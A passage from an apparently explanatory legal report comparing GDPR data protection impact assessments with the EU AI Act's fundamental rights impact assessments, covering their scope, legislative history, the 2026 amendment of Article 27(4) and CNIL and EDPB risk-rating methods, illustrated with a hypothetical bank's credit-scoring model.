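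Research on DPIAs themselves is harder to find, partly because controllers do not have to publish them. Rehak and colleagues examined the published DPIA for Germany's Covid contact-tracing app, which came out in June 2020. They found that the first version had serious weaknesses and only briefly considered the risk from the organisation that ran the app. The DPIA improved greatly afterwards. This is only one case, but it shows that a DPIA can be weak even on data protection.

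Mantelero claims that DPIAs pay minimal attention to other rights, but gives no sample and cites a 2021 study he wrote with Esposito. The two FRA reports support the claim, but they cannot show how common the problem is among lenders.

The evidence also does little to show what the law requires. A controller that ignores discrimination in its DPIA may simply be breaking Article 35, and the requirement stays the same even if most controllers break it. Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, an article for the marketing news site PPC Land, reports that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and still received a fine under Article 35.

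It is also unfair to compare DPIAs as organisations write them with FRIAs as the AI Act describes them. No deployer will have to carry out a FRIA before December 2027, and the first ones may have the same faults as DPIAs. ENNHRI itself worries that organisations will leave FRIAs entirely to their data protection officers to save effort. It wants people with expertise in fundamental rights to take part, which would be sensible for DPIAs too.

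### How data protection categories can hide other rights

Mantelero (2026) raises a further objection, which would apply even to a DPIA that mentions other rights. The source is *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note for researchers who apply for EU funding, which is not official EU guidance. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, Mantelero accepts that a DPIA should already look beyond data protection. But Mantelero argues that assessors end up justifying their decisions in data protection categories, which "largely obscures the rationale of the assessment" for the other rights.

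The bank's treatment of migrants shows how this could happen. In its DPIA, the bank might discuss the disparity under the GDPR's accuracy principle. It would check that the applicants' records were correct and up to date, find few errors and rate the risk as low. It might then apply data minimisation, the principle that a controller should use no more data than it needs, and delete the nationality field. Both steps are reasonable, but neither addresses whether the bank treats migrants fairly. The model could still disadvantage them through another feature, such as a short credit history in the country.

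If the bank started its assessment from Article 21 of the Charter, it would instead compare the rates of wrongful refusal for migrants and other applicants, and ask whether the feature behind the disparity served a legitimate aim. It would then have to consider whether another method could predict repayment nearly as well with less harm to migrants, for example by accepting rent payments as evidence of reliability. This assessment would show a regulator why the bank had kept or changed the model, whereas the DPIA would show only that the data were accurate and not excessive.

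The contents list of the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form from Catalonia, helps explain the concern. Its DPIA part covers the GDPR's principles, including fairness, minimisation, storage limitation and accuracy, and then the rights the GDPR gives data subjects, such as access and erasure. The entry for "risks to people" comes after a long series of questions about data.

Mantelero's objection, however, is to how people organise a DPIA. Article 35 sets minimum contents and prescribes no headings, so the bank can include a section on discrimination and analyse it in the terms of discrimination law. Fairness is also a GDPR principle, and a controller could discuss the disparity under that principle. The objection is a good reason to write DPIAs differently, but it does not show that the AI Act protects more.

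### How the deployer will use the system

The AI Act is more explicit than the GDPR about the circumstances in which people will use a system, since a FRIA must cover human oversight and complaints. ENNHRI adds that a complaint procedure does little to help people who do not know what the system does. It therefore wants deployers to publish the fullest possible version of each FRIA, with narrow exceptions such as trade secrets.

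Article 35 of the GDPR does not mention human oversight or complaints, but it requires the controller to consider the context of the processing and to plan safeguards. A bank that relied on loan officers to catch the model's mistakes would have to include their review among those safeguards. The AI Act's advantage here is that it explicitly requires the bank to address human oversight.

Describing human oversight also does not guarantee that it works. FRA found that providers and deployers relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard, and warned that people tend to trust a system's output too much. For example, a loan officer with two minutes for each application will probably confirm most of the system's refusals.

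The GDPR is more demanding on whether the organisation should use the system at all, because only a DPIA must expressly assess necessity and proportionality. ENNHRI wants the FRIA template to fill this gap with "zero questions", a term from the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI. Deployers would have to explain whether AI is the most suitable solution, whether they considered alternatives without automation, and what would happen if they did not use AI. ENNHRI cites a human rights assessment in Rotterdam, which concluded that the city should not use a fraud detection system because of doubts about its transparency and legality.

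Article 27 arguably contains the necessity and proportionality test implicitly. Article 52 of the Charter allows limits on rights only if they are necessary and proportionate, so a deployer can hardly judge the impact on a Charter right without considering both. But Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, describes Article 27's list of contents as exhaustive, which makes it harder to add anything to the required minimum. The Catalan form puts necessity and proportionality in its DPIA part.

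*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) raises another doubt about how much a FRIA covers. It treats point (d) of Article 27(1) as the crucial provision and argues that, because this point is about the risk of harm, a deployer assesses the impact on rights only indirectly. The paper should be read with some care, since it also lists environmental considerations and a six-week consultation period as FRIA requirements, and neither is in the final Article 27.

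The European Commission is accepting comments on its draft template until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, so its questions could make FRIAs broader in practice than the text of Article 27 suggests.

### How few organisations must carry out a FRIA

The AI Act's broad concern for affected people does little for them if no one has to carry out a FRIA. According to Gill-Pedro, the Commission's original proposal did not include this duty. The European Parliament added it for all deployers of high-risk systems, and negotiations with the member states then limited it mainly to public bodies.

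High-risk systems may be a minority. FRA cites a 2023 study in which the German organisation appliedAI reviewed more than 100 AI systems in use at companies. The organisation classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify about 40%. The study predates the final Act, including the exemption in Article 6(3), so the figures are only a rough guide.

Gill-Pedro argues that member states and their public authorities may conduct more thorough FRIAs than Article 27 requires, conduct them where it requires none, and decide against using a system as a result. A town council could therefore assess its burglary forecasts even if Annex III does not list them. But this freedom does not add to the AI Act's requirements, and Gill-Pedro's argument concerns public bodies, so it does not imply that private companies must do more.

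### Four senses of "wider"

The two laws can be compared by the interests they protect, the people they protect, the activities that require an assessment, and the organisations that must carry it out. The result changes with the comparison:

| Sense of "wider" | DPIA | FRIA | Which is wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests protected | Rights and freedoms, perhaps including ordinary rights and economic interests | Rights in the Charter | The DPIA, if one reads "rights and freedoms" literally |
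| People protected | Natural persons under Article 35(1), but only data subjects under Article 35(7)(c) | Affected persons and groups | The FRIA on a narrow reading of Article 35, otherwise neither by much |
| Activities caught | High-risk processing of personal data, with or without AI | Most uses in Annex III, with or without personal data | The DPIA by a large margin, though it misses cases such as the ambulance service |
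| Organisations bound | Any controller whose processing is high-risk | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers | The DPIA by a large margin |

Much of the disagreement comes from writers comparing the two assessments on different points. Pandit and Rintamäki call the DPIA broader because of the interests it protects, while ENNHRI is mostly concerned with groups and with rights that DPIAs neglect, so both can be right.

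The row on people matters to the bank, but the last two rows don't, because it has to carry out both assessments anyway. If its DPIA covers only the 40,000 applicants, its FRIA will have to add the refused couple's children and the homeowners in the postcode that the model marks down. If the DPIA follows the wording of Article 35(1), which refers to "natural persons", it will already include them.

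## The view that one assessment is enough

If the bank's DPIA already covers the refused couple's children and the homeowners in the marked-down postcode, the bank may reasonably ask why it also needs a FRIA. While the AI Act was still a draft, opponents of the FRIA argued that the GDPR already made organisations assess risks to fundamental rights, so a second duty would only make them repeat the work.

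The view that one assessment is enough could mean that one set of facts, and perhaps one document, can serve both laws. It could also make the much stronger claim that a good DPIA leaves no legal question to assess in a FRIA. The evidence is fairly good for the first claim but much weaker for the second.

### Who made the claim

The proponents of this argument are hard to identify. Lawrence-Archer examined it in an August 2023 opinion for the law firm and consultancy AWO, but attributed it only to unnamed "others", on the client's instructions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, came closest to adopting it officially. According to Agence Europe's July 2023 news report *Presidency of EU Council sounds out member states on key issues*, the Council's version of the AI Act contained no FRIA and kept to the GDPR's rules on risks to rights and freedoms. Governments may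 have thought that a DPIA was sufficient, or they may not have wanted another duty.

Two trade associations made more general complaints about duplication, neither of which concerned DPIAs. CCIA Europe's *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023), a position paper from a technology industry association, urged lawmakers to prevent duplicate legal requirements "at all costs", but its examples were laws on online platforms and political advertising. Bitkom's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), from the German digital industry association, made a similar plea about product legislation.

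### From Article 29a to Article 27

The Commission's 2021 proposal told deployers to use the provider's information in their DPIAs, where the GDPR required one, and went no further. In June 2022, two committees of the European Parliament debated some 3,000 amendments to it. Brando Benifei, one of the members steering the bill, called a fundamental rights assessment a crucial point that the proposal lacked, as Agence Europe's *MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments to protect fundamental rights* reported. A year later Parliament adopted its own version of the Act, with the assessment in a new Article 29a. The final Article 27 is a good deal narrower:

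| | Parliament's Article 29a (2023) | Article 27 as adopted (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | All deployers of Annex III systems, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers |
| Contents | Also compliance with fundamental rights law, harm to vulnerable groups and the environment, and a detailed plan to reduce the harm | Six items, including what the deployer will do if the risks materialise |
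| If the deployer cannot plan how to reduce the risks | It must not use the system, and must inform the provider and the authority | No such rule |
| Consultation | All but small and medium-sized companies involve representatives of affected people as far as possible, with six weeks to respond | Recital 96 says that deployers could involve them where appropriate |
| Publication | Public authorities and the largest platforms publish a summary | Public authorities enter a summary in an EU database, under Annex VIII |
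| Link to the DPIA | The deployer conducts the two "in conjunction" and publishes the DPIA as an addendum | The FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA |

Parliament and the Council settled these differences in negotiations during the second half of 2023. Agence Europe's *Under 'AI Act', Council of the EU could accept European Parliament's request* reported in July that Spain, which then chaired the Council, was asking governments whether they could be flexible on the assessment. The Brussels Privacy Hub and more than 150 academics feared that the negotiators would weaken the duty. According to a notice from DPIALab, a research group in Brussels, their appeal called for clear criteria, published results and the involvement of the people affected.

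The link between the FRIA and the DPIA was still unsettled in November. Wolters Kluwer's *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues*, a legal blog post, described a problem with the addendum rule in Parliament's text. An ordinary private company did not have to publish its FRIA, but the rule required it to publish its DPIA as an attachment to the FRIA. The company's duty to publish would then seem to depend on whether the GDPR required a DPIA.

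The compromise kept the FRIA but removed or weakened most of the features that set it apart from a DPIA. The claim that the two assessments are much the same is therefore more plausible for the adopted law than for Parliament's text.

### The 2023 legal opinion

Lawrence-Archer examined the claim against Parliament's text, before these changes. Besides the DPIA, opponents of the FRIA relied on Article 9 of the draft, which made providers manage the risks of their systems, and Articles 61 to 63, on monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents. The opinion concluded that none of these made a FRIA redundant.

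The answers on the AI Act's own provisions are convincing. A provider often can't know how its customers will use a system. Software that predicts problem-solving skill might set the starting level in an online game or sort applicants for government jobs, and only the second use poses much risk to anyone's rights. The company that sells the bank its scoring system can't know how many recent migrants will apply there. A FRIA is supposed to help prevent harm, but incident reports come after it has happened.

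On the DPIA, the opinion's main argument was that the GDPR requires one only for personal data. It gave four examples of systems that could harm people without using such data:

- a navigation app that sends traffic through quiet residential streets;
- police patrols that follow anonymous crime statistics;
- rail fares that rise with demand;
- border patrols that look for migrants' boats along past routes.

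The gap is real, but these examples are weaker evidence of it than they were in 2023. Annex III of the final Act does not seem to list any of the four uses, so probably none of them would require a FRIA either.

The opinion also argued that an AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act when the data processing is not high-risk under the GDPR. Its example was software that schedules job interviews. The draft Act treated any AI system intended for recruitment as high-risk, but arranging appointments would hardly justify a DPIA. The final Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, which weakens this example too.

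Lawrence-Archer also wrote in the opinion that controllers seldom assess fundamental rights in a DPIA. This claim relied on the client's instructions, though the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has since found much the same in its interviews. Lawrence-Archer supported it with official guidance, such as the Irish regulator's examples of risks, which included improper disclosure and keeping data too long but not discrimination by an algorithm.

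The procedural argument has weakened the most since the opinion was written. The opinion praised the FRIA because deployers would have to consult widely, some would have to publish a summary, and all would have to abandon a system whose risks they could not reduce. The final AI Act dropped the last of these duties and kept little of the others. The GDPR may now be the stricter law on this point. Under Article 36, a controller must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing if its DPIA shows that the risk would remain high despite the planned safeguards. A deployer whose FRIA shows an equally high risk only has to notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

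Even so, the opinion treated the overlap as easy to resolve by requiring organisations to conduct the two assessments together. Its disagreement with the FRIA's opponents was about whether a DPIA covers all the relevant risks, and had little to do with paperwork.

### How often both duties apply

The best evidence of overlap comes from Pandit and Rintamäki. Article 35(4) of the GDPR requires each national data protection authority to list the kinds of processing that need a DPIA. In earlier work, the two reviewed 30 of these lists, together with the GDPR itself and the EU-level guidelines, and found 94 distinct conditions that can make a DPIA necessary. Some apply only in certain countries, so the same activity may need a DPIA in one member state and not in another.

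They then compared the conditions with the 25 uses they counted in Annex III of the AI Act. A DPIA was necessary for 22 of these uses and could be necessary for the other three, depending on the circumstances. An organisation that has to carry out a FRIA will therefore nearly always have to carry out a DPIA as well, if it is also the controller.

The reverse is not true, as the supermarket chain's hiring software shows. The count also doesn't show what the assessments contain. A restaurant kitchen may need both a fire inspection and a hygiene inspection, but the inspectors check different things.

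### Matching the information

Pandit and Rintamäki's later paper deals with the contents. They first listed the information that a DPIA needs. Article 35 asks for a "systematic description" without explaining the term, so they filled in the details from other articles of the GDPR and arrived at 18 items, such as the purposes, the categories of data, the storage periods and the degree of automation. They did the same for the FRIA and sorted its information into six groups: the system's intended purposes, the organisations and people involved, the data, how the deployer will install and use the system, how the provider developed it, and how it works. Finally, they set the clauses of the two articles side by side:

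| Part of the assessment | What matched | What did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Purposes, people, data, scale, profiling, data quality | The legal basis for processing, which only a DPIA needs; non-personal data, training data, user interfaces and planned changes, which belong to a FRIA |
| Necessity and proportionality | Whether the means suit the purpose | The GDPR tests the processing of data, and the AI Act, by implication, the use of the system |
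| Risks | Likelihood, severity and effects on rights | The legal terms for harm, and the range of rights |
| Measures | Safeguards for personal data that also reduce the risks of the AI system | The AI Act's wider set of measures, such as human oversight and accuracy requirements |

Some of the mismatches are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. For example, if the provider trained the system on personal data, details of the training may belong in a DPIA too. The researchers concluded that a deployer could finish its DPIA first and reuse it in the FRIA, or work on both at once, and that the same software could support either approach.

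Their list for the FRIA is probably too long. They took much of it from the AI Act's rules on technical documentation, which providers write mainly for the authorities. The information from the provider that a deployer must take into account is mostly the instructions for use. The bank may never see a full account of how its supplier trained the scoring model, and Article 27 does not clearly require one. The information gap between the two assessments may therefore be smaller than the mapping suggests.

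However, the matched requirements share only a topic. Both laws require a purpose, but the GDPR means the controller's purpose in processing data, while the AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends. Pandit and Rintamäki compared legal requirements, not completed assessments, and left a detailed alignment for future work.

### What the amendment of Article 27(4) changed

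Their work started from the 2024 version of Article 27(4), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its reference page *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. Under it, if a DPIA already met any of the obligations in Article 27, the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA. The Act did not explain "complement". A deployer could take it to mean that the FRIA need only add what the DPIA lacked, or that the deployer had to write a full FRIA as well as the DPIA.

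The European Parliament and Council replaced the paragraph through Article 1(13) of Regulation 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The paragraph still applies only if the DPIA already meets one of the obligations. But the deployer now "may" include "cross-references to the relevant sections" of the DPIA in its FRIA, or "include relevant parts thereof". The new paragraph 5 requires the AI Office's template to allow both options where relevant.

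The amendment replaced an unclear statement about how the DPIA and the FRIA relate with clear permission for the deployer to reuse material "when conducting" the FRIA. That wording implies that the deployer still conducts a FRIA, and paragraphs 1 to 3 of Article 27 are unchanged. The DPIA therefore does not replace the FRIA, all six elements remain compulsory, and the deployer must still notify the authority. The new text may even be stricter in one respect. Under the old wording, a deployer could argue that its FRIA need not cover anything already in the DPIA, whereas it now has to copy the passage or refer to it.

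None of the regulation's 47 recitals explains the change. According to Recital 2, the general aim of the amendments is to make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. A rule that let organisations skip the FRIA would fit poorly with that aim.

The permission also does not allow a FRIA to replace a DPIA. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended, still provides that the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from specific exceptions unrelated to impact assessments. The bank would therefore still need a DPIA even if it had written a thorough FRIA, though it could use the same paragraphs in both.

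How much of its DPIA the bank can reuse depends on what the DPIA contains. The bank could probably copy a description of how loan officers use the score into the FRIA, but if the DPIA lists only applicants, the bank would have to add the other affected persons.

### Whether the overlap is a burden

Before the amendment, Parliament's industry committee commissioned a study of how the AI Act interacts with other digital laws. In that study, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) found that the DPIA and the FRIA create extra compliance work because they cover partly the same issues under different procedures and authorities. They wrote that the deeper difficulty is that the two laws mean different things by "high risk", and added that the laws hold different actors responsible.

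One example in the study is a public employer that uses AI in recruitment. The study found it unclear whether and when the employer must redo its DPIA and FRIA if the provider updates the system. Article 35(11) of the GDPR does require a review at least when the risk changes, and the AI Act has its own duty to update a FRIA. The practical problem remains, because the employer may not be able to tell what an update has done.

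The study's analysis of the two assessments gives no estimate of the hours or money involved. Graux and colleagues were also more cautious in that analysis than in their headline finding. They concluded that the lack of alignment burdens organisations in practice but is "not strictly a legal inconsistency", and they warned that harmonising the two laws could weaken the distinct protection each offers. Their short-term recommendations included joint guidance and the mutual recognition of DPIAs and FRIAs.

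Mantelero (2025) replied on 28 October in *About DPIA and FRIA*. He welcomed the idea of joint templates, which he was already developing with the Catalan data protection authority, but rejected the word "duplication". He argued that the two duties overlap only when an AI system processes personal data and the controller is also the deployer, and that in those cases Article 27(4) required the deployer to complement the DPIA, not repeat it. In his view, organisations that do the same work twice have applied the law badly.

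Mantelero also argued that the study had confused how a system is classified with how its use is assessed. Annex III classifies systems in the abstract, but the FRIA that follows examines the particular context of use, much as a DPIA does. This seems right, and it removes much of the supposed conflict between the two kinds of "high risk". He called the point about different authorities partly incorrect too, because in several countries the data protection authority also enforces the AI Act.

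According to Mantelero, Germany had suggested abolishing the FRIA. He answered that the rights would remain in force without Article 27, so organisations would avoid an assessment but face more lawsuits and redesigns later. He also raised a possible conflict of interest, since some of the study's authors belong to a law firm that advises technology companies. Mantelero has a stake too, because he designs FRIA models.

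Much of the dispute is about what to call the extra work. Both sides accept that the assessments overlap, that they are legally distinct and that shared templates would help. The 2026 amendment supports Mantelero's reading more clearly than the text he relied on, because it expressly allows copying from the DPIA. It does not provide the mutual recognition that the study proposed, so the market surveillance authority may find the copied passages inadequate for a FRIA even if a data protection authority is satisfied with the bank's DPIA.

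### The proposal to standardise DPIAs

A deployer can reuse a DPIA more easily if all DPIAs follow the same format. Lewis and colleagues note that national data protection authorities suggest and accept different formats. They warn that similar variation in FRIAs could cause trouble for AI products sold across the single market.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to Article 35 as part of a wider bill on digital rules, separate from the amendment of the AI Act that became Regulation 2026/1744. EU-wide lists would replace the national lists of processing that does or does not need a DPIA. The European Data Protection Board would also prepare a common template and method, which the Commission could adopt. The board has already drafted a template on its own initiative, but the current Article 35 does not require controllers to use it.

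The bill was still a proposal in the summer of 2026. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note dated 22 June, went to the Permanent Representatives Committee, where the member states' ambassadors prepare the Council's decisions. If the change becomes law, a single list will replace the differing lists behind the 94 conditions, and the FRIA template could refer to fixed sections of a standard DPIA. The Commission's version would leave "rights and freedoms" undefined in Article 35, so the dispute over how broad the term is would continue.

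### Shared facts and separate questions

Suppose the bank's model uses seven years of repayment history. Both assessments would record this, but the bank would need to write it down only once. Under the GDPR, it has to ask whether it needs all seven years, or whether three would predict repayment nearly as well. For the FRIA, it has to ask whom the long period harms. One applicant may have missed payments during an illness six years ago, while another has lived in the country for only two years and has little history to show. The bank could justify the seven years under the GDPR's rules on data without considering either applicant.

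A difference in information also does not prove that the legal questions differ. Pandit and Rintamäki assigned details of the training data to the FRIA, but the bank might need those details for both assessments to find out why the model misjudges migrants.

A DPIA could cover every question about rights in a FRIA if "rights and freedoms" included every Charter right, the controller considered everyone affected, and the harm came from processing personal data. The bank could write such a DPIA, but the ambulance service could not, because its anonymous totals are not personal data.

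## How likelihood and severity are rated under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a controller rates risk twice. During screening, it judges whether its planned processing is risky enough to need a DPIA. In the DPIA, it rates each risk by likelihood (how probable the harm is) and severity (how serious the harm would be). The GDPR contains few detailed rules for either step, so most of the detail comes from guidance.

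### Screening

The Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines, which lawyers often cite by their number, WP248 rev.01, give nine criteria for screening. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) reproduces them as boxes to tick. The bank's scoring system would meet most of them:

| Criterion | What it covers | Does the bank meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | Profiling and prediction, for example from a person's economic situation or reliability | Yes |
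| Automated decisions | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes |
| Systematic monitoring | Observing or controlling people | No, unless it tracks customers' accounts |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Health, ethnic origin, criminal records and similar data | Arguable |
| Large scale | Many people, much data, a long duration or a wide area | Probably, with 40,000 applicants a year |
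| Matching or combining datasets | Joining data from separate sources | Arguable, if it adds a credit agency's records |
| Vulnerable people | People who cannot easily object, because the controller has more power | Arguable, at least for recent migrants |
| Innovative technology | New technical or organisational solutions | Probably, because it uses AI |
| Barrier to a right, service or contract | Processing that can itself stop people from obtaining one | Yes |

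Financial records are arguably sensitive data. They are not among the GDPR's special categories, but CNIL's *PIA, knowledge bases* (2018), a guide from the French data protection authority, lists bank data among the data that people perceive as sensitive. It is also arguable whether the criterion on combining datasets is met, because it is aimed at combinations that people would not reasonably expect, and most loan applicants expect a credit check.

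According to Rijo, the guidelines say that processing that meets two criteria will require a DPIA in most cases, and that one criterion can be enough. Article 35(3) already requires a DPIA for the bank's kind of scoring, so this rule of thumb matters more to the small lender with thirty applicants a year, which Article 35(3) may not cover. That lender still scores people, makes significant decisions about them and can deny them a contract, so it meets three criteria and would usually have to carry out a DPIA anyway.

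The number of criteria that processing meets is only a rough guide to its risk. Those three criteria largely describe the same event, the refusal of a loan. The guidelines also let a controller conclude that processing is not high-risk even if it meets several criteria, as long as the controller records its reasons and the views of its data protection officer.

National lists can override the count. If a data protection authority puts a type of processing on its Article 35(4) list, controllers under that authority must carry out a DPIA for it, however few criteria it meets. An authority may also publish a list of exempt processing under Article 35(5). The EDPB has tried to bring the Article 35(4) lists closer together, but they still differ. Rijo reports that in September 2018 the EDPB issued 22 opinions on draft lists, asking some authorities to add types of processing and others to remove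 types that did not pose a high risk.

### What the recitals require

Recital 75 of the GDPR describes risks "of varying likelihood and severity" and lists the damage they may cause. Under recital 76, the controller determines likelihood and severity from the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, using an "objective assessment" to establish whether there is a risk or a high risk. Under recital 90, the controller uses the DPIA to assess the "particular likelihood and severity" of the high risk, and also considers its sources.

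The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) defines the first three of recital 76's four factors. Nature is how the controller handles the data, including the technology used. Scope is the extent of the processing, such as the number of people, the geographical reach and how often it happens to each person. Context covers the surrounding circumstances, including the controller's relationship with the data subjects and whether any of them are vulnerable. For the bank, the nature is automated scoring, the scope is 40,000 applicants a year, and the context includes migrants with short credit histories who may have few other lenders. The fourth factor, purpose, is to decide who gets a loan.

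For an assessment to be "objective", the controller needs reasons that someone else could check, though they don't have to be numerical. Under the Working Party's guidelines, a DPIA also takes the perspective of the data subjects. The bank's finance department might see a wrongly refused mortgage as a small loss of interest income, but in the DPIA the bank has to rate the harm to the applicant.

The GDPR does not prescribe a scale or a formula. Recital 76 distinguishes only two outcomes, risk and high risk, so a controller that uses four or five levels has to decide which of them count as high risk.

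### The French four-level scales

France's authority, the CNIL, has one of the most detailed national methods, and it still offers the guides on its page *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)*, its name for a DPIA. The 2018 guide with the scales defines four levels of severity by how well people could recover from the harm:

| Severity | Effect on data subjects | Some of the CNIL's examples |
|---|---|---|
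| 1. Negligible | None, or a few inconveniences that they overcome without any problem | Spam, time lost in repeating formalities |
| 2. Limited | Significant inconveniences that they can overcome despite a few difficulties | Denial of a commercial service, higher insurance prices, inaccurate profiling |
| 3. Significant | Significant consequences that they should be able to overcome, but with real and serious difficulties | A lost home loan, loss of housing or a job, serious psychological illness |
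| 4. Maximum | Significant or even irreversible consequences that they may not overcome | Substantial debts, inability to work, death |

Likelihood depends on how easily a risk source, such as a thief or a careless employee, could carry out a threat by exploiting weaknesses in whatever holds the data. The CNIL illustrates the four levels with the theft of paper documents:

- **1. Negligible:** it does not seem possible, because the documents are in a room with both a badge reader and an access code.
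- **2. Limited:** it seems difficult, because the room has only a badge reader.
- **3. Significant:** it seems possible, because anyone who checks in at reception can reach the offices.
- **4. Maximum:** it seems extremely easy, because the documents are in a public lobby.

The controller picks the level that fits best and may then adjust it. For example, it may raise the severity if many recipients get the data, or the likelihood if the system is open to the internet. The CNIL warns that its examples of severity could be very different in another context.

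CNIL's *PIA, methodology* (2015) explains how to combine the two ratings. The controller starts with a "feared event", a breach of data security, and rates the severity of its possible effects. It then rates the likelihood of each threat that could cause the event. The risk has the severity of the event and the likelihood of the most likely threat. The controller plots these two ratings on a four-by-four map and does not multiply them.

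Suppose the bank is assessing the risk of an unwanted change to applicants' repayment records. Someone could lose a mortgage as a result, so the bank rates the severity at 3. It rates the likelihood of an outsider breaking into the database at 2, and of a clerk mistakenly entering the debt of someone with the same name at 3. The overall likelihood is the higher of the two, 3. A second check on every entry might reduce it to 2, but the severity would stay at 3 because anyone whose record was still wrong could still lose a mortgage.

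This method misses a major risk in the bank's case. CNIL's *PIA, templates* (2018) has rows for only three feared events: illegitimate access to data, unwanted change to data and disappearance of data. The bank can wrongly refuse migrants six times as often as other applicants without any of these happening, because every record may be correct and secure. The severity scale mentions lost home loans and a feeling of discrimination, but the method rates them only as consequences of a security breach.

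The CNIL set this limit because it treats the principles in the GDPR's predecessor, such as a legitimate purpose and limited data collection, as "non-negotiable". Under its 2015 guide, a controller must respect them whatever the likelihood or severity of a risk, so an employer cannot defend an unlawful purpose by showing that harm is improbable. The 2018 templates keep the principles separate from the ratings, and the controller marks its measures under each principle as acceptable or open to improvement. But the templates do not include non-discrimination among the principles, so a bank could fill in every row and still easily miss the disparity, even though the CNIL uses "privacy" in these guides as shorthand for all fundamental rights and freedoms.

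### The status of the EDPB's template

The EDPB adopted version 1.0 of its template and explainer on 10 March 2026. It announced them on 14 April in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), which says controllers can choose their own method of rating risk. A bank could therefore use the French scales and record the results in the EDPB template.

The consultation ran until 9 June. The EDPB planned to finalise the template afterwards, and national authorities would then adopt it as their only template or align their own with it. Version 1.0 still appears to be current, as the EDPB's summaries of its September and November 2026 meetings do not mention a final template.

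*EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, by the law firm Matheson, advises controllers to compare their own forms with version 1.0 of the template now, because the Commission's proposed changes to Article 35 may make it compulsory.

### Designed effects and accidents

The template separates two kinds of risk that the French method treats differently. Section 3 covers the effects of processing when it works as the controller designed it and everyone follows the rules. Section 4 covers accidents, malfunctions, unlawful acts and attacks. For both, the controller describes the threat, how it could come about, its source and its impact on data subjects' rights and freedoms.

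The EDPB gives long retention periods and unique identifiers as examples of sources for section 3. Its examples for section 4 include software bugs, wrong access rights, emails to the wrong recipient, staff who abuse their access, and ransomware. In section 4, controllers must consider at least illegitimate access, undesired modification and disappearance of data, the same three events that the French templates rate.

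The bank's disparity would normally belong in section 3, because the data is correct and the software has no fault. The model gives migrants low scores because it relies on length of credit history. If an engineer had caused the disparity by loading the wrong dataset, it would belong in section 4.

Some cases are hard to place in either section 3 or section 4. The EDPB describes the root cause of section 4 threats as a deviation from the "intended, compliant state". If the disparity is unlawful indirect discrimination, the model is working as intended but the bank is not complying with the law. Section 3 is probably still the best place to describe the problem, because the cause lies in the design and better security would not fix it.

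The controller then lists the risks from both sections together and rates the likelihood and severity of each, so the choice of section matters less. For example, a biased model that works as designed is rated alongside a data leak. Section 3 also includes the necessity and proportionality test, so the controller has to weigh the effects of the processing as designed against its benefits before rating those effects. The bank would have to show there that relying on credit history is effective and that no less intrusive method would serve its purpose.

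### Inherent risk and aggravating factors

The first rating in the template is of inherent risk. The EDPB uses this term for the risk given the measures the controller has already planned, whereas many risk methods use it for the risk before any safeguards. If the bank has always intended loan officers to review refusals, it takes that review into account when rating inherent risk.

Controllers usually calculate the risk level as likelihood multiplied by severity, often on scales of two to five levels. The EDPB calls this the standard approach but does not require it. The controller has to explain what its levels mean and which results it considers acceptable.

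It can then adjust the result for "modulating factors", which make a risk more or less serious without being its main source. Aggravating factors include a very large number of data subjects, highly sensitive data, exposure to outside attackers, and data subjects who are dependent or vulnerable. The EDPB lists children, patients, workers and migrants as examples of such people, so the bank has reason to raise its rating for migrant applicants.

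The explainer also lists the planned safeguards as mitigating factors. The inherent risk already reflects those safeguards, so they could be counted twice. If the bank lowers the likelihood because loan officers review refusals, it should not lower the final level again for the same review.

The EDPB defines likelihood as the likelihood that the threat materialises, but does not specify whether this means for one person or for anyone at all. A recent migrant who applies to the bank has a 5% chance of being wrongly refused, but with 2,000 such applicants a year, the bank is practically certain to wrongly refuse some of them.

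The choice can change the outcome of the DPIA. Suppose the bank rates severity at 3, the French level for a lost home loan, and treats a product of 8 or more as high. It gives a probability between 2% and 20% a likelihood of 3, anything from 0.1% up to 2% a likelihood of 2, and near certainty a likelihood of 4. It then plans an extra measure, which is to accept rent payments as evidence of reliability, and expects this to cut the rate of wrong refusals among migrants from 5% to 1.5%:

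| | Before the extra measure | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Migrants wrongly refused per year | 100 | 30 |
| Likelihood for one migrant | 3 | 2 |
| Resulting risk level | 9 (high) | 6 (not high) |
| Likelihood that it happens to any migrant | 4 | 4 |
| Resulting risk level | 12 (high) | 12 (high) |

If the bank rates the likelihood that anyone will be wrongly refused, a measure that spares 70 people a year does not change the score. Rating the likelihood for one person captures the improvement, but not how many people remain affected. The EDPB's list of aggravating factors suggests that controllers should start with one person, because the list includes the number of data subjects as a separate factor. The bank would then have to decide whether 30 wrong refusals in a vulnerable group justify raising the 6 back to "high". The explainer does not weight these factors, so two careful banks could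 reach different answers.

### Very severe but unlikely risks

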